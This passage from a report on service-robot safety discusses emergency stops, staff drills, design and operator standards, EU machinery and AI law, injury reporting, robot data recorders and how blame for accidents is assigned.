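The pharmacist at Mercy Hospital Jefferson can monitor her robots closely and see their camera images. Eisenhauer does not mention whether she can stop one from her desk. If she can't, she is tracking the robots rather than supervising them, and can only telephone the ward if she sees one heading for a patient. A robot's cameras may also miss a foot beside its wheel that a person in the corridor would see at once.

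A passing nurse at UNC Hospitals is authorized to stop a TUG robot with its button but may not expect to have to. Under the notice, staff must not touch a moving TUG except in an emergency, and a new employee might hesitate over whether a robot slowly pushing a drip stand counts as an emergency. It would be safer to tell staff that they may stop a robot whenever they are worried and that nobody will blame them for a late delivery.

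Staff need an emergency stop they can reach from wherever the robot has pinned them or their patient. Having a robot halt when touched, as Stanford's do, is not enough, because a robot can restart by itself after a protective stop. The Haidilao staff in Cupertino had time, a clear view and presumably the authority to stop their robot, but they were searching for an app while they held it back.

A hospital can test all of this in a few minutes with a drill. At three in the morning, a manager could block a robot with an empty bed and ask the nearest nurse to stop it and get help. The manager would note whether the nurse found the button, how long the support line took to answer, whether staff at the remote centre noticed the problem without being told, and who came to move the robot. The next day, the manager could check whether the event was in the incident log.

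## Standards, legal duties and accident investigation

Standards for service robots are voluntary, and most of the law that mentions autonomous machines applies to their manufacturers. Operators mainly have the general duties of any employer or business open to the public. For example, no standard requires a hospital to test how its night staff respond to a blocked robot. The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

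| Rule | Who has the duty | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, robot design | Maker | Voluntary | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June 2026 |
| UL 3300, robot design | Maker | Voluntary | Current edition on sale since April 2025 |
| ISO 31101, running a robot service | Operator | Voluntary | Published November 2023 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Maker | Law | Applies from 20 January 2027; an older directive applies until then |
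| EU rules on high-risk AI in machines | Maker | Law | Due by 2 August 2028 |
| US reporting of severe injuries | Employer | Law | In force, for employees only |

### Design standards for makers

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist someone and robots that carry people, but not toys or medical robots (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). The hazards listed in the standard include battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong decisions by the robot and people not noticing the robot.

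The 2014 edition is for "personal care robots", a term that hardly fits robots that carry trays in restaurants. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers professional and commercial robots as well as personal ones. It bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people come into contact, and has more on functional safety, meaning how reliably a safety device works. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026.

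The revision excludes medical applications. Carrying linen presumably doesn't count as one, but it is less clear whether carrying cancer drugs does. A hospital should ask the manufacturer to confirm in writing that the standard covers the robot's intended use.

UL 3300 is the North American counterpart. UL (2020), an American safety-testing company, first issued it as a set of test requirements, and it is now a joint American and Canadian standard. Makers must design the robot so that it does not endanger anyone in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. Climbing on a serving robot, as children might, is surely foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must address how the robot moves, what happens if someone pushes or tampers with it, and who will use it.

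The current edition, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), includes commercial robots that can keep running without the intervention of an instructed or skilled person. Vendors sell robots as able to do this, but they don't always work without help in hospitals. Each of ChristianaCare's robots had a full-time helper in 2022. A robot designed to work alone could meet the standard and still need a trained helper in a particular building, so certification alone doesn't justify leaving the helper out of the budget.

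The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sent staff to a September 2025 meeting on changes to UL 3300. CPSC's *TC 3300 Proposal Review Virtual Meeting* (2025) classes the meeting as a "voluntary standards meeting", which means manufacturers are not required to follow UL 3300.

### A safety system for operators

Even a well-designed robot leaves some risks for the operator to manage. ISO 31101, *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023), sets safety management requirements for organisations that run service robots. Its examples of these services include carrying goods to hospital patients and delivering food to restaurant customers.

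The standard depends on information going both ways. The maker tells the operator which risks remain after design, and the operator reports back what it learns in use. The operator then repeats a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. A restaurant that wants a robot to serve hot soup might go through it like this:

1. **Risk assessment.** The manager lists what could go wrong, such as a child running into the robot, and judges how likely and how serious each event is. She then chooses a precaution for each, perhaps lids on the bowls or a rule that people carry the soup.
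2. **Named responsibilities.** She decides who may start the robot, who checks the aisles and who has the authority to take it out of service on a busy night.
3. **Training and communication.** Staff practise stopping the robot and show that they can do it. Diners also need to know what to do when it arrives, as do people who are only passing.
4. **Incident response.** Staff know who will stop the robot, who will cool a burn and who will save the robot's log before anyone restarts it.
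5. **Review.** The manager records hazardous events, audits the arrangements and corrects what failed. She repeats the risk assessment when she changes the menu or moves the tables.

The steps follow the standard's structure, but the soup, the lids and the manager are made up for illustration. ChristianaCare already did much of this with its issue log and weekly meeting. A hospital that followed ISO 31101 would also need a way to handle hazardous events, and ChristianaCare's log had no listed field for them.

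ISO allows several organisations to meet the requirements jointly, as long as they cover all of them. This suits a hospital whose vendor monitors its robots from another state. ISO also warns that one operator's system may not transfer directly to different robots, places or users, so a care group's lobby procedures may not work on a dementia ward.

ISO 31101 is for any organisation that "wishes to" improve the safety of its robot service. It is not a product standard, so a hospital could have excellent training records and still use a robot with poor brakes. Following it may have a practical benefit even where no law requires it. The restaurant in Chaozhou lost half its case because it could not prove that it had done enough to protect customers. A written risk assessment and training records might have helped, provided that staff had followed the assessment and their training.

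### The EU's new machinery law

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that manufacturers must design each machine to meet a list of essential safety requirements, assess and document its compliance, and attach the CE mark. The change will affect hospitals gradually because, according to IBF Solutions, dealers can still sell machines that were placed on the market under the old directive before that date.

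Several of the requirements in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023) address problems that earlier incidents exposed. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices intended to detect people, pets and other obstacles that could create a risk, or do both. Hospitals cannot fence off a ward corridor, so their robots will need the detection devices. The regulation does not specify how thin an object these devices must detect, so whether a robot must detect a drip stand depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and the technical standards.

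Where remote supervision is relevant, the rules are stricter. The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movement and surroundings, directly or through a camera. The robot must alert the supervisor to danger and must not run when the supervisory function is off. A support centre that restarts robots using only a list of fault codes would not meet these rules. The robot must also perform its own safety functions while it follows a remote order. Nobody had tested this on the TUG when Cynerio disclosed the TUG's flaws.

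The rule could cause problems when a hospital's network fails, because robots that lose supervision would have to stop wherever they are. The regulation separately requires that a lost connection not create a hazard. A maker could meet both requirements by having the robot move to the side of the corridor before it stops, provided there is room.

The emergency stop must be easy to see, quick to reach and available in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. However, the regulation's section on driving exempts the "travelling function" from these rules and sets separate braking requirements, some of which assume there is a driver. The emergency-stop rule would clearly apply to the arms of a dancing robot, but the maker of a cart whose only dangerous movement is driving might argue that its product is exempt. A hospital can avoid this dispute by requiring an emergency-stop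 button in its purchase contract.

The regulation also requires makers to ensure that "reasonably foreseeable human errors" do not lead to hazardous situations. A machine with several modes that need different protective measures must have a selector that locks, or some other way of restricting certain functions to certain people. A maker who sold a robot like Cupertino's in the EU under these rules would struggle to blame an employee for pressing "crazy dance" in a tight space, because pressing the wrong button is a highly foreseeable error.

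### What is left of the AI Act for robots

The EU's AI Act places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

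Most of the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks in Europe, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

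Few delivery robots may qualify as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, whose Department for the Economy sets out two conditions in its *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The AI must protect people's health and safety or be able to endanger them if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that normally needs an outside assessment. A camera system that recognises people and makes the robot brake could meet the first condition, but software that picks the quickest route to the pharmacy would not, because the law treats efficiency and convenience as separate from safety. Many robots rely on a laser scanner and ordinary software to stop, so they would probably fall outside the high-risk rules even if they use AI to answer diners' questions. The British government also expects few current machines to qualify.

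Under the Act, a restaurant or hospital that uses an AI system outside the high-risk category still has one duty, which is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the July changes, it doesn't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding. A short course on how chatbots work might satisfy this duty even if it doesn't teach staff how to stop a robot.

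### Who has to report an injury

American employers have a general duty to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Even employers who don't have to keep injury records must tell OSHA about an employee's death or any of the severe injuries listed earlier (eCFR). They must report a death within eight hours and a severe injury within 24 hours, according to the regulation as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024).

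Under a second time limit, an employer has to report a hospital stay only if it begins within 24 hours of the accident, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. If a robot knocks over a nurse on Monday morning and the hospital admits her on Wednesday after a scan shows a fracture, her employer does not have to report the stay.

The rule would not have applied if the robot had knocked over a patient. Some American states require hospitals to report certain serious harm to patients, such as a fatal fall, but these reporting systems are not designed to identify incidents involving robots. A restaurant does not have to tell OSHA when its robot scalds a customer.

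Reporting could also depend on whether the robot is a medical device. In both American and EU law, that depends on whether the maker intends the product for a medical purpose. A linen cart has no medical purpose, and a robot that carries medicines probably doesn't either, because the medicine treats the patient, not the robot. The robot that took temperatures and blood pressure in Shanghai and Wuhan is much more likely to qualify. American hospitals and nursing homes have to report deaths and serious injuries that medical devices may have caused, so a delivery robot that isn't a medical device falls outside this reporting duty too.

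Winfield and colleagues noted that a care home in England could report a robot accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, because a care home is also a workplace. They doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. Britain's RIDDOR scheme covers only certain kinds of injury and near miss, so they went too far in writing that accidents with workplace robots, including near misses, would certainly have to be reported to the Health and Safety Executive.

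EU rules for high-risk AI in machines should eventually require makers to report serious incidents. If a robot breaks a care home resident's hip and the home tells nobody, the maker may not know there is an incident to report. Operators that follow ISO 31101 are expected to pass such information back to the maker, but the standard is voluntary.

### A flight recorder for robots

Reporting an injury is of limited use if nobody can establish what happened. Winfield and colleagues, a group of robotics, computing and safety researchers at three English universities, proposed investigating robot accidents in roughly the same way as air crashes. Each robot would carry a data recorder, which they call an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical not to have one. Investigators would combine its data with witness accounts and look for causes rather than someone to punish.

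The recorder would store timestamped sensor readings, software decisions and motor commands. The team used Pepper, the humanoid from the Japanese care-home trials, as an example. Pepper has 25 sensors and 20 motors. Its recorder would keep sampled camera images and sound, screen touches, joint positions, the robot's speech, its battery level, its network connection and its location in the building. Ideally it would store both the audio of a spoken command and the robot's transcription of it, so that investigators could tell a bad command from a misunderstood one.

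Storage should not be much of an obstacle. If, for illustration, each of Pepper's two cameras saved one 50-kilobyte image a second, a full day would take up 2 × 86,400 × 50 kB, or 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Retaining the data is harder. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders only 30 seconds, before overwriting it. If a care worker finds a bruise two days after a robot bumped a resident, a 24-hour recorder will already have overwritten the collision data. Someone has to notice the accident and save the data in time, or the recorder has to lock the record automatically whenever the bumper touches something.

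Privacy is harder to solve, because a recorder in a care home would hold images and conversations of people who may be undressed, confused or close to death, and many of them could not consent. Winfield and colleagues count privacy violations among the harms robots can cause, but their outline of the recorder sets no rules for who may view its images. Investigators could answer most questions about a delivery robot's collision from its speed, scanner distance readings, bumper signals and commands, without images of recognisable faces.

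The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to keep a record like a black box's, but much narrower. If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself, its maker must enable it to record the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the record must be kept for one year. Many delivery robots run fixed software, so the rule would not cover them. The record is also kept "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the legal requirements, when a national authority gives reasons for asking. The provision gives an injured diner no right to see the record, although a court might order its release under other law. It would not help the family in Xiangyang who asked for the log of the robot that kicked their daughter.

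### Rose's fall, a hypothetical case

Winfield and colleagues invented an accident to show how an inquiry would work. Rose, an elderly woman who lives alone in a retirement complex, has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take medicine and calls for help if she falls. One afternoon a neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot is wandering about and has not called anyone.

The investigators first talk to the people involved. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and after the fall she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. A paramedic says the robot was moving aimlessly. The cleaner says she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires.

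The recorder's data then show problems that no witness noticed. Over the previous 24 hours, the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home, including around the time she fell. Its camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data. It had asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

The team arranges these facts using why-because analysis. For each event, investigators ask what had to happen, or fail to happen, for it to occur. They then imagine the case without each suspected cause, and rule it out as a necessary cause if the outcome would have been the same. The team draws two diagrams tracing events back to their causes, one for the fall and one for the missing alarm. The robot did not cause the fall, but it failed to raise the alarm because every way it could have registered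 the fall or alerted someone had failed.

The bracelet shows why the method is useful. A relative might say that Rose would have got help if she had worn it, but the bracelet reached the robot through the same hub, so it would not have worked with the connection down. The test has a weakness here, because it also seems to rule out the hub failure as a cause. Even with the hub working, the bracelet would not have raised an alarm from inside a drawer. When either of two failures is enough to block an alarm, fixing only one changes nothing, and a careless investigator could conclude that neither mattered. The team avoids this by putting both in the diagram and recommending a remedy for each.

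Shared equipment can make several safeguards little better than one. Suppose there are four ways to raise an alarm, each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent. All four fail together only once in 10,000 falls (0.1⁴). If all four also need a hub that is down 5% of the time, they fail together in about 5% of falls, 500 times as often. A hospital whose lift calls, remote support and robot alarms all use one wireless network has a similar weakness. (These failure rates are invented.)

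The team therefore first recommends a backup connection through the mobile phone network. Second, it recommends that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. Its other recommendations are an emergency telephone line for the hub, more sensitive microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet and an instruction to the cleaner not to disinfect the robot. The last would be a bad rule in a hospital, where robots need regular cleaning to avoid spreading infection. Makers of hospital robots should instead supply sensors that tolerate disinfectant.

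Winfield and colleagues suggest a team of five to investigate real accidents: an independent lead investigator, an expert on how people and robots interact, an expert on hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the robot's maker. The last two have inside knowledge that the others need, but each has an employer to protect, so the independent members should control the data and write the conclusions. In 2020 no public body specialised in such accidents, which left the maker to investigate its own robot. A hospital could meanwhile set up a smaller version of the team to investigate its own near misses, as airlines do.

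The case of Rose illustrates the method but does not test it, because the researchers who wrote the story also supplied the right answer. To test it, they planned three mock accidents with real robots in the RoboTIPS research programme, involving assisted living, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the injured people, the witnesses and the investigators. The test would be most informative if two teams investigated the same accident, one with the recorder's data and one without, and the organisers compared each team's conclusions with what actually happened.

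### The worker nearest the robot

An inquiry into causes also protects people from unfair blame. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), M. C. Elish studied accidents in aviation, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that people near an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers, because these people "take on the blame for errors or accidents not entirely in their control" (quoted by Winfield and colleagues).

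Several incidents described earlier fit this pattern. An employee of the Cupertino restaurant and the manufacturer of the Shenzhen robot each blamed someone for pressing the wrong button. Both mistakes may have happened as described, but someone else designed the controls, chose the location and decided how much training was enough.

Makers can fairly reply that hospitals and restaurants control many of the conditions their robots work in, such as how far apart the tables stand, whether children run in the aisles, how many people work the night shift and whether anyone has shown those workers the emergency stop. ISO 31101 is based on the same division between design and operation. The Xiangyang museum could have put up a barrier whichever robot it hired.

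This argument is much stronger against the museum than against the person holding the remote control, because the organisation controls layout, staffing and training, and the worker usually controls none of them. Suppose one associate looks after three robots, and one of them rolls into a patient while the associate is freeing another. The associate could not have been in both places, but the manager who set the staffing ratio could have foreseen the problem, and so could the maker, if it had advised the hospital that one person was enough.

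A worker who knowingly covers a robot's scanner to make it go faster deserves some of the blame for what it hits. It is reasonable to hold workers responsible for risks that they knew about and had the training, time and authority to prevent. By that standard, a nurse who fails to stop a moving robot has a strong defence if her hospital has told her not to touch robots.

Removing blame from an inquiry can make it harder for the injured person to get compensation, which may require proof of fault. In aviation, the material that safety investigators collect may be unavailable for lawsuits, so that witnesses can speak freely. If robot inquiries applied the same rule to all material, a restaurant could give its robot's log to investigators and then refuse it to the family of a scalded child. It would be fairer to protect only what people tell the investigators. A nurse could then admit that she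 had silenced an alarm without losing her job, and the patient's lawyer could still find out how fast the robot was going.
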